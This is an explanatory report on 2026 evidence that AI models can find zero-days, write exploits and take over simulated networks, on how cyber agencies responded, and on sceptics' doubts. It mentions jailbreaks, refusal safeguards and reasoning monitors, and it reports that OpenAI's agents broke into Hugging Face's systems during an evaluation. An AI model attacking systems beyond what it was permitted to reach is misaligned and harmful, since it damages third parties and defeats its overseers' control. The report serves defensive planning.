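# Why a demonstrated AI hacking capability matters before the model is released

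## What was demonstrated and who could use it

In 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published evidence that AI models can find unknown flaws in widely used software, write code that exploits them, and take over a simulated company network without a person guiding each step. Such published evidence counts as a demonstration whether or not the public can use the model. In most cases the public could not, or could use only a version that refuses such work. National cyber agencies still told organisations to start preparing, because they expected other models to catch up. Others doubted that such results should change much. Much of that dispute depends on which model was used, what safeguards it had, who had access to it, and who outside the company could check the results.

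### Flaws, exploits and patches

A company website might have a password-reset page that is meant to send a new password to the address on file, but sends it to whatever address the visitor types in because the programmer left out a check. The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its set-up that an attacker can use. An attacker writes a short script that enters the administrator's user name and the attacker's own address, picks up the email and logs in. That script is an *exploit*, code or a procedure that turns a vulnerability into unauthorised access or control. The flaw is a *zero-day* while the software's maker has no fix, usually because it does not know about the mistake. The fix, a new version with the check added, is a *patch*, and it protects only the sites that install it.

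Installing a patch on every affected machine can take a long time. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, describes what usually happens when all goes well. A finder reports the flaw to the developer, the developer releases a patch, and the people who run the software then have to find and update their machines, sometimes millions of them. Attackers can start as soon as the patch and the flaw are public, when many machines are still vulnerable.

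It is hard to look for software flaws in a purely defensive way. To tell a real vulnerability from a harmless oddity, a tester has to work out which input triggers it, and that input is already the first half of an exploit. Maintainers also want the input so they can reproduce the fault and confirm that their patch works. Attackers and defenders therefore do the same work until one uses the flaw and the other reports it. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, and chained them so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine. Anthropic reported the vulnerabilities and the maintainers patched them, but a finder who kept them secret could have used the same work to attack other people's machines.

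A single vulnerability rarely gives an attacker control of a company's whole network. To test whether a model can carry out a longer attack, evaluators use a *cyber range*, a simulated network for practising attack and defence. Experts build AISI's ranges from hosts, services and vulnerabilities arranged in a chain, so a model that starts with a foothold in the network must complete a series of steps to reach the goal.

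### Withheld from the public: Claude Mythos Preview

The public first heard of Mythos Preview by accident, when Fortune (2026) reported on 26 March 2026 that Anthropic had left a draft blog post about the model in an unsecured, publicly searchable data store. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model with "early access customers" and called it "a step change". In a statement carried in a second article by Fortune (2026), it played down the leaked material as early drafts of possible publications. But the draft warned of a coming wave of models whose exploits would "far outpace the efforts of defenders", as quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

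On 7 April, twelve days after the leak, Anthropic officially announced the model and said it did not plan to make it generally available. It gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive work. Anthropic named eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other, unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. Two months later, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic put the starting membership at roughly 50 and announced about 150 more members.

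Members could use the model on their own products and on open-source software. Anthropic expected the work to include penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), so members could use the model for attack as well as defence. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. IAPS pointed out that without a full list of members, nobody could tell how much of this help reached the maintainers of open-source projects, many of whom have little money for security. Makers of industrial control equipment such as Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric also appeared to be missing from the membership.

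Anthropic's biggest claim was that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major browser and operating system. Outsiders couldn't check that claim, but they could check some of the others. Anthropic published technical details for a subset of the flaws that maintainers had already patched. Besides the Linux flaws, its examples were a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. A competent programmer could inspect the code to see whether these were real.

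For many of the unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash instead. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and in practice nobody can produce a second document that yields the same string. Once Anthropic releases a write-up, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text existed on 7 April. Until then, outsiders can't tell from the hash whether the flaw is serious or even exists.

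Anthropic published a 244-page model card, a document on the model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic had never before published a model card without putting the model on the market. Ireland's NCSC, in *National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) statement on Anthropic’s Mythos Preview model*, described the model as "currently unavailable for independent testing", but AISI, a UK government institute, ran Mythos Preview on its own ranges in April. It became the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in 3 of 10 attempts, though it got stuck on another range. These tests confirmed that the model was unusually good at network attacks, but Anthropic was still the only source for the count of zero-days.

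### Announced before release: GPT-6 Astra

Four months later OpenAI warned the public about a model that it fully intended to sell. OpenAI grades its models against its Preparedness Framework, a set of company rules, first published in December 2023, that ties safeguards to levels of capability. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention. (Hardened means deliberately secured against attack.)
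- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, an upcoming model. It had reached that conclusion the night before. This is a weaker claim than a finding that Astra was at that level, but it was enough for OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Customers that day could not use Astra, only GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated one level lower, at "High". OpenAI gave no scores to support its conclusion, so there was little to check, but it promised that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test Astra.

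In July, before the warning, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI said Astra was not involved, but it paused certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back larger training runs for future versions for longer, and restarted the large run on 28 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Its evidence came partly from benchmarks and partly from tests in which experts used Astra to find previously unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and the model built working exploits from them. OpenAI still judged its safeguards sufficient for a release. It would allow advanced cyber work first for a small group of testers and then for users of Daybreak Blue,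 its access route for defenders.

The release began two days later, on 3 September, when a limited set of organisations received the model. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that subscribers to the paid ChatGPT plans would follow "over the coming days", along with developers who call the model from their own programs through OpenAI, Microsoft Azure or Amazon's Bedrock service. The version on sale was more restricted than the one OpenAI had tested. It would review code for security problems and write patches, but it would refuse to create a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows a flaw to be usable. OpenAI counts the validation of such programs as defensive work and planned to permit more of it through Daybreak in the following weeks. The launch-day restrictions therefore blocked some defensive work too, for the reason that the password page illustrates.

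A subscriber could not test the Critical rating by trying the product. OpenAI had obtained its published exploit scores with production safeguards off or with Daybreak Blue access. The commercial version had protections, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described as more training against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its refusals) and monitors that watch the model's reasoning and actions. Irregular, a security firm that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that offensive use "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", though it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. That seems slightly at odds with OpenAI's definition of Critical, which concerns hardened systems, but the two firms may mean different things by "hardened".

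### On sale, but tested without safeguards

Paying customers already had the models by the time of the third kind of demonstration. OpenAI began selling GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, on 17 November. Rojas reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026) that ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users got it the same day, and that developers could use it for $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

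On 1 December AISI announced that both Astra models had beaten Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, which imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* contrasts it with the April range, which simulated a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger controls, and its builders planted no route in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models started from a machine with network access and no login credentials, and had to recover a scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research section. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a set-up error put them further inside than AISI had intended. Both models succeeded in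 every run that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

AISI tested a different version of GPT-6.2 Astra from the one customers received. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI ran a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, a few days before the launch, with the cyber safeguards switched off. The commercial version had tighter default limits than its predecessor. OpenAI admitted that it was less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work, as Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports. OpenAI also said that access to the cyber functions required separate vetting, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian report based on the Guardian.

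Outsiders could judge this result better than those in April or August because the tester, AISI, was not selling the models. AISI published a technical report with caveats. The security company SpecterOps had helped to build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped to review its security design. AISI also said that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models, so an outside body had now backed what in August had been a company's suspicion about its own models. An ordinary security researcher still could not repeat the experiment, because it requires both the range and a copy of the model without its safeguards.

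The safeguards against attackers also differed. Mythos Preview was restricted to a list of customers, so someone outside Glasswing had no account to misuse. Anyone could pay for the Astra models on general sale, which relied on refusals and monitoring to prevent misuse. Those protections can fail in small ways. Infobae notes that in early tests GPT-6.2 Astra resisted attempts to get round its rules less well than GPT-6 Astra had, and that OpenAI then adjusted its refusal limits.

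### The order of events, and the agencies

| Date (2026) | Event | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Fortune reports the leaked draft on Mythos Preview | Early-access customers |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | Eleven named partners and over 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic expands Glasswing | Roughly 50 initial partners, with about 150 organisations to join |
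| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out the Critical level for Astra | No customers |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms the Critical level | No customers yet |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of organisations, then paying users, with safeguards |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens three tiers of cyber access, which include the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 | Security professionals who qualify; Glasswing members move to one of the tiers |
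| 10–13 November | AISI tests GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI, with cyber safeguards off |
| 17 November | OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra on sale | Paying users, with safeguards |
| 1 December | AISI publishes the Zero Energy result | Paying users, with safeguards |

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examine models in cooperation with the developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary. Other bodies advise the organisations that might be attacked. They include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the United States and four separate agencies called the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in the UK, Ireland, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The UK's NCSC published its own advice alongside the Zero Energy result, in a post by its deputy chief technology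 officer, Peter Haigh. Ireland's NCSC, which leads the response to major cyber incidents across the Irish government, had only Anthropic's published technical material to work from when it issued its statement on Mythos Preview.

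## The cyber agencies' case for acting on a demonstration

No cyber agency wrote its argument out in full. Between March and December 2026 the agencies published advisories, blog posts and one joint statement, and most of them gave only a part of it. Put together, the parts come to this:

1. An AI model can do work that used to need a skilled attacker, such as finding unknown vulnerabilities, exploiting them, or taking over a network with little human help.
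2. Other developers will soon have models that match it.
3. Attackers will then have the capability too. Some of the matching models will be open-weight, which means that anyone can download them and the developer can neither withdraw them nor enforce safeguards.
4. Organisations need longer than that to patch, replace or isolate their weak systems.
5. They should therefore start when the capability is demonstrated, without waiting for attackers to get it.

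Several agencies also gave a reason to prepare that does not depend on attackers. They expect software makers to use the new models to find flaws in their own products, which will produce a wave of patches for everyone else to install. A company would have to prepare for those patches even if it expected Anthropic never to release Mythos Preview to the public.

### Whether others will match it, and attackers will have it

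In April most agencies had only Anthropic's word for what Mythos Preview could do, and they worded their advice to show this. Singapore's CSA wrote in its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (15 April 2026) that the newest models could "reportedly" cut the work of finding flaws and building exploits from months to hours. In *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (23 April 2026), New Zealand's NCSC attributed the claim about zero-days to Anthropic. It added that other models could also find flaws, but could not yet turn them into working exploits automatically.

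The UK NCSC made its case in a blog post written with AISI and published on 30 March, eight days before Anthropic's announcement. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* described the post as showing how organisations could build foundations now that would help defenders stay ahead as AI improved. At that point the case rested on a trend AISI had found, the rapid progress of AI agents on realistic attacks.

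In an open letter to business leaders on 15 April, the UK minister Liz Kendall noted that OpenAI had just expanded its own cyber access programme and said of other developers that "we expect more to follow". Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* quotes the letter. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, similarly cited OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and a vulnerability-finding system from the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group as signs of "a capability class that is likely to diffuse". The Chinese example matters because no British or American access programme would cover it.

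The agencies differed more on when attackers would have the capability. On 13 April Ireland's NCSC wrote that "at present the advantage is with cyber defenders". Major technology vendors had the new model, and the agency saw no indication that attackers had anything comparable. In its *CSC Statement* of 16 April, the Isle of Man's cyber security centre likewise saw "no immediate threat", although it expected developers to release similar models to the public.

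The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence agency that also gives official cyber security advice, took a harder line. On 30 April, seventeen days after the Irish statement, ASD (2026) wrote that organisations could not treat such capabilities as "rare or unique". Researchers had by then used cheap open-weight models to reproduce many of Mythos Preview's techniques for finding vulnerabilities. ASD therefore considered it "no longer safe" to assume that hostile actors would trail the best models by many months.

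These two statements can both be true. Ireland's agency was describing who had the whole capability in mid-April, while ASD was telling organisations what to assume when they plan. ASD's evidence concerned one part of an attack, the search for flaws. In the same advisory, ASD noted that human experts still affected the results and that most individuals might not have access to the computing power for a frontier-level system. A company could conclude from the Irish statement, unlike the Australian one, that it still had some time to prepare. But Ireland's agency told its readers to start immediately by listing their equipment and checking which of it no longer received updates.

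In July, ASD described a way to get the capability without a frontier model. A good harness, which is software that lets AI tools plan tasks, check results and work together, can get strong results from widely available models. ASD recommended harnesses to defenders and warned that attackers could use them too. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Frontier artificial intelligence* goes furthest, telling organisations to assume that enhanced AI tools may be available to attackers "of all levels", so they are not meant to count on any delay before attackers have the capability.

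A capable model is not enough for a successful attack. Mathur quotes AISI's warning that an attacker would have to get into the target and then evade anyone monitoring the network, or act before they could respond.

### Why repair might take longer

Repairing a modern, supported program can be as simple as installing an update. The agencies worried more about old equipment. Ollie Whitehouse, the UK NCSC's chief technology officer, pointed out on 1 May that some technology is out of support and cannot receive updates, so its owner has to replace it or bring it back into support. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* also reports an estimate from Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust that most organisations scan for vulnerabilities once a month or at best once a week, and some only once a quarter. A company that scans quarterly could take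 three months to notice a flaw.

Attackers also need fewer approvals than defenders. Dave Chismon, the UK NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that organisational politics holds defenders up more than technical problems do. They must show beforehand that a change won't harm the business, and setting up a team to monitor a network means settling legal questions and moving data out of live systems. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that he called it an "inconvenient truth" that AI-enabled attacks would grow while automated defence might struggle to keep up. He advised defenders to keep improving security by traditional means and not wait for AI to do it.

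This testimony from experienced people makes it plausible that many organisations need longer than a few months, but it gives no typical repair time to compare with the lag. The Dutch NCSC made a narrower demand that is easier to check, about the time between a patch's release and its installation. Techzine's *Dutch government warns against controversial Anthropic Mythos model* quotes its view that "delays of days or weeks no longer fit the current threat landscape". A well-run organisation can shorten that delay far more easily than it can replace a factory's control system.

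### The patch wave

Whitehouse was worried about the number of fixes before any of the 2026 demonstrations. In October 2025 he told a London audience that AI would become very good at revealing flaws while organisations lacked the capacity "to triage and respond", The Independent reported in *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’*. He expected a "painful correction", after which the country would be better off.

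By 1 May 2026, Whitehouse was saying that organisations should prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across all the technology they use. The Record summarises the cause as decades of technical debt, meaning insecure or outdated code that nobody has gone back to fix. AI could expose flaws in much less time than the years people would have needed. In the passage that Computer Weekly quotes, Whitehouse expected the correction of this debt to reach open-source, commercial and online software.

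Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox 150. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had found 22 in Firefox 148, according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security*. Mythos Preview found far more flaws, but no new kinds. Firefox users hardly noticed the fixes because browsers mostly update themselves. The same number of fixes in hospital or factory software would require a great deal of testing and downtime.

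Other agencies also expected the wave, but for different reasons. Ireland's NCSC expected vendors with access to the restricted model to disclose more flaws. The Isle of Man's agency expected disclosures to speed up as developers released similar models to the public, but its *Spotlight* for May and June 2026 took up the term "patch wave" and attributed the wave to the rapid adoption of AI.

They also disagreed somewhat about how organisations should handle patches. On 9 April ASD (2026) had asked organisations to adopt a "patch every day" mentality and to consider installing every patch, whatever its severity rating. Its reasons were that an attacker can chain several minor flaws together and that the people who assign ratings may fall behind. Whitehouse preferred automatic updates where possible, and otherwise wanted organisations to rank patches by risk, starting with internet-facing equipment.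 Canada's agency, like ASD, suggested testing patches for less time before installing them. That shortens the period in which attackers can use a known flaw, but it increases the risk that a faulty patch will take down a working system.

### The statements side by side

On 22 June, the heads of six cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the United States) issued a joint statement. They wrote of how quickly frontier models will transform cyber capabilities: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They did not name a model or estimate when attackers would match one. They also wrote that adversaries were already using AI, so their case for urgency would hold even if every developer withheld its best model.

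| Agency | Date (2026) | On others or attackers having the capability | On repair and patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK NCSC, with AISI | 30 March | AI capabilities will keep improving | Build foundations now |
| ASD | 9 April | Attack capabilities will become more widely available | Vendors will issue patches faster; patch every day |
| Ireland's NCSC | 13 April | No sign that attackers have it | More disclosures; few options for old systems |
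| Isle of Man's CSC | 16 April | Similar models will reach the public; no immediate threat | More disclosures; patch without delay |
| New Zealand's NCSC | 23 April | Attackers can exploit newly found flaws faster | Ask whether the organisation could patch more often |
| ASD | 30 April | Unsafe to assume that attackers lag by many months | Improve the fundamentals "now, not later" |
| UK NCSC | 1 May | AI can exploit technical debt at scale in skilled hands | Prepare for a patch wave; replace unsupported technology |
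| Five Eyes cyber security agencies | 22 June | Months, not years; adversaries already use AI | Speed up patching; unsupported systems are liabilities |
| UK NCSC | 1 December | Comparable open models likely during 2027 | Patch within hours; take unpatchable systems offline |
| Dutch NCSC | After 7 April | Attacks will become faster and more automated | Delays of days or weeks are too long |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | After 7 April | Assume that attackers of all levels may have it | Attackers may outpace both the fixes and their installation |

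In April, New Zealand's NCSC was asking leaders how they would manage if they had to patch more often. By 18 June its tone had hardened, and it was telling organisations to "assume that they will be compromised".

### A timing example

Suppose a company needs 12 months to replace or isolate its weak systems, and attackers get a comparable model 5 months after the demonstration. If the company starts on the day of the demonstration, it is exposed for 7 months, from month 5 to month 12. If it waits until attackers have the model, it finishes in month 17 and is exposed for 12 months.

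If remediation takes R months and attackers get the capability L months after the demonstration, a company that starts remediation at the demonstration is exposed for max(0, R − L) months, compared with R months if it waits until attackers have the capability. A company that starts s months after the demonstration, where s is at most L, is exposed for max(0, s + R − L) months. When R is larger than L, each month of delay up to L adds a month of exposure.

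The example also shows that the agencies' conclusion depends on how soon others match the demonstrated capability. Techzine reports experts' estimates that others would have comparable capabilities within 6 to 18 months. If it took them 18 months, the same company could wait half a year after the demonstration and still finish in time, so starting immediately would be cautious but not necessary.

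A very short lag leaves defenders worse off and also limits how much an early start can help. An early start saves the smaller of R and L, so shortening the lag from 5 months to one reduces the saving from 5 months to one. Canada's planning assumption amounts to a lag of zero, so its cyber agency emphasizes surviving an attack. It tells operators of critical infrastructure to prepare to work with compromised systems or while cut off from outside networks.

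The example counts the lag from the demonstration, but a model can be on sale well before anyone publishes a test of it. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and AISI published its Zero Energy result on 1 December. If open-weight developers need the UK NCSC's figure of 4 to 6 months from the release, they would catch up between early January and early March 2027. A company that started on 1 December would have a head start of one to three months, and with R = 12 it would be exposed for nine to eleven months.

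R also varies from system to system. A company may be able to patch its website in a day, so starting early helps little there, and may not be possible if the vendor hasn't written the patch yet. The company can start slower work at the demonstration, such as finding out what it owns, disconnecting systems that needn't be online and replacing those that are no longer supported. If it disconnects the most exposed systems first, it may remove much of the risk in the first few weeks, but the formula treats it as fully exposed until all the work is done.

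The formula also treats the company as safe until attackers get the new capability, although ordinary attackers already break into weak systems. It assumes that the work ends, but the list of systems that count as weak would probably grow as capabilities improve. Kendall's letter cited AISI's estimate that frontier cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, and at that rate they would double three times during a 12-month programme. The formula also leaves out the downsides of starting early, since rushed changes cause outages and the money has other uses. The comparison still holds for an organisation with slow, badly exposed systems, but the 7 and the 12 are illustrations, not estimates of harm.

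### The UK's forecast and its advice of 1 December

On 3 November the UK NCSC published its annual review and told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical national infrastructure within two years. It thought China was best placed to carry one out. The agency also judged it "highly likely" that ransomware with AI-powered malware would hit such infrastructure by 2028, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. Ransomware locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. Launching the review, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said there was "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents", according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*.

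Horne feared that attackers would use AI to find, at a new scale and pace, flaws that organisations had tolerated for too long. He did not expect AI to invent new ways of attacking. The UK NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed.

The review's incident figures cannot confirm the forecast, because they cover the year to 31 August 2026, which ended the day before OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating for Astra. The agency received 1,831 reports of attacks that year and gave support in 337 cases, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Outsiders cannot fully check the basis for the forecast, because the agency's assessments draw partly on classified intelligence, but they will be able to see in two years whether it was right.

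Four weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest range. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would do so, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The same day, 1 December, the UK NCSC published Peter Haigh's post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Haigh wrote that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". He concluded that a risk assessment from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date and that its owner should review it.

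The UK NCSC published a forecast in 2025 of AI's effect on cyber threats to 2027. The agency already thought it highly likely that AI tools would open up intrusion to a wider range of states and other attackers. So the direction of the older analysis has held up, though its timing and scale probably need revising. The NCSC has since replaced its forecast with *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), an assessment that runs to 2028.

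Haigh hedged what he took from the test. It did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He did think it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. He expected open-weight models with comparable skills during 2027. Help Net Security lists what he wanted organisations to do about it:

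- Take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, and put the rest behind identity checks or a company VPN (a private, encrypted connection).
- Keep track of which systems remain exposed and who owns them.
- Fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days.
- Watch continuously for signs of a break-in, and plan how to isolate and restore systems.
- Replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and until then assume that someone may already have compromised them.
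- Use passkeys (log-ins tied to a device, with no password to steal) where possible and multi-factor authentication elsewhere, protect administrator accounts, keep tested backups and rehearse for incidents.

### The objection that none of this is new

A security manager could have written most of that list years ago, as Haigh admitted. In April the trade body techUK noted in *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* that the government was recommending the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones. This raises the question of what a demonstration adds if the advice is the same without one.

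The agencies answered that a demonstration makes their advice more urgent. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Haigh as writing, "What is new is the urgency", and the Five Eyes agencies had said much the same in June. techUK also thought the change was in the speed and scale at which people can now find vulnerabilities. The advice partly supports this. Keeping backups is old advice, but patching within hours, installing minor patches along with the serious ones and treating an unpatchable system as already compromised are stricter than what many organisations do now.

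Still, the objection has some force. Ireland's NCSC says it has been warning publicly about AI and cyber security since 2023, and in 2025 Whitehouse was predicting a painful correction. Organisations that did nothing then may have needed staff and money more than a warning, and a more urgent warning doesn't provide either. Haber made a similar point about the American government agencies that might have to patch within days while short of people, funding and expertise.

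The familiar advice would also help without any new AI capability. ITPro, citing the annual review, reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through a public-facing application, phishing, a misused account or a remote-access service. Companies have good reason to close those routes anyway, so the demonstration has to justify only when they start, and how far it does so depends on the organisation. A software firm that installs patches overnight has little to gain from starting earlier. A water company whose control systems haven't been updated in a decade may already be too late to finish before attackers gain the capability, and each month it waits adds to its exposure.

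## The sceptics' case that a demonstration changes little

Some critics doubted that the demonstrations gave organisations a reason to hurry. Some distrusted Anthropic because it had a product to sell. Others accepted the results but saw them as ordinary progress, or pointed out that attackers were still getting in by guessing passwords and had little need for a model that finds zero-days.

### A company with something to sell

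In The Tech Report's April 2026 interview *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier complained that people were coming to believe in an "amazing step change" when the evidence suggested it might not be one. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told the Guardian that Anthropic had not "substantiated" the model's capabilities, according to Claw Times. On X she said Anthropic had left out how many of the reported flaws were false alarms, how the model compared with existing security tools, and how much checking people had done by hand. These omissions matter because a tool that flags every odd line of code will also report thousands of flaws, most of which experts then have to discard.

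Sceptics usually attributed any exaggeration to Anthropic's coming IPO, its first sale of shares to the public. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument against a commentator named Wiblin, who had called the decision to withhold the model a costly sacrifice. Wiblin thought a release would probably lift Anthropic's annualised revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The post objects that he gave no basis for that figure, and that Anthropic may have published its claims to build excitement about a model that wasn't ready.

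Later events count against the suggestion that the model wasn't ready. Two weeks after the announcement, Mozilla released a version of Firefox with fixes for flaws that the model had found. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) treated this as important data in the debate over hype. So the model worked for an outside organisation. Anthropic may still have lacked the computing power to offer it to everyone, and a company about to sell shares gains from an impressive claim whether or not it is true. That motive is a good reason to ask for proof, but it can't settle whether the claim is true.

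Little proof was available in April. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. In AISI's early test, the model succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time. The magazine took this as a sign that the danger was real but "more bounded" than Anthropic had implied. Sky News' *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* (2026) reported that AISI had independently confirmed Anthropic's assessment. That overstates AISI's finding, because it tested the model's skill, not Anthropic's count of zero-days.

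Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, ran the model on his own code and got one confirmed vulnerability. He saw only an incremental improvement over existing tools, according to *The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk* (Schmitter, 2026). Mozilla's results with Firefox were different, perhaps partly because Firefox has far more code than curl.

In *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, on his security blog flyingpenguin, Davi Ottenheimer examines a test from Anthropic's model card in which a model receives a set of bugs and tries to build exploits from them. Without the two most productive bugs, Mythos Preview succeeded only about 4% of the time, which Ottenheimer considers indistinguishable from the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to the card, Sonnet 4.6 also picked out those two bugs as promising but could not turn them into the building blocks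 of an exploit. Ottenheimer concludes that the two models are equally good at choosing targets. That may be right, but an attacker needs a working exploit, and one is enough. The test supports a narrower claim than Anthropic made in its publicity, but it still shows an important difference between the models.

Anthropic later published figures that partly answer Khlaaf. Ottenheimer reports that six firms and Anthropic's own staff had checked about 1,750 of the model's findings and confirmed 1,587 (90.6%), including 1,094 of high or critical severity. He objects that the model had produced tens of thousands of findings, that nobody had checked the rest, and that Anthropic pointed to only 75 fixes. The 90.6% rate applies to the rest only if the checked findings were typical, and the reviewers may well have started with the most promising ones. The confirmed total of serious flaws was about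 1,100, somewhat short of the "thousands" that Anthropic had claimed in April. The many unchecked findings could include many more serious flaws or rather few.

The charge of commercial motive therefore weakened during the year but did not go away. It applies most to the April advisories, which relied on Anthropic's own account, and least to the test AISI ran itself in December.

### Progress close to the trend

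Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, had already said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seemed to have "graduated from the same school of hype and exaggeration" as OpenAI's Sam Altman. In May he argued separately, in the essay *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that the gain was close to the existing trend and no cause for alarm.

Gary Marcus criticised a graph from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. ClawdBytes (2026) reports that METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours and that some forecasters worried the model had "broken" the measuring tools. According to PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus*, Marcus replied that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that software tasks are a poor guide to general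 ability, and that the improvement may have come from adding symbolic tools (conventional programs that follow fixed rules) rather than from scaling up the model.

A 50% success rate would be unacceptable in payroll software, but an attacker can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.5, four attempts give a 94% chance. With p = 0.3, the rate at which Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulated company network in April, five attempts give 83%. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model may fail each time for the same reason and a failed attempt may alert the defenders. The formula therefore overstates the attacker's chances, but retries can still make an unreliable tool useful to an attacker.

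Marcus's point about tools matters for the debate over AI research, but it gives little reassurance to someone running a company network, because an attack does the same harm whether the skill came from the model or from the software around it. If much of the skill comes from the software, others can catch up more easily, since they can write or copy such software without training a frontier model.

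The claim about the trend is harder to dismiss, and AISI and the UK NCSC could accept most of it, since their advice of 30 March was already based on a steep trend. If Marcus is right, the date a company announces a model has no special importance, and a well-informed organisation should have started work before April. AISI wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest range, but one missed forecast about one test is weak evidence that the trend has broken.

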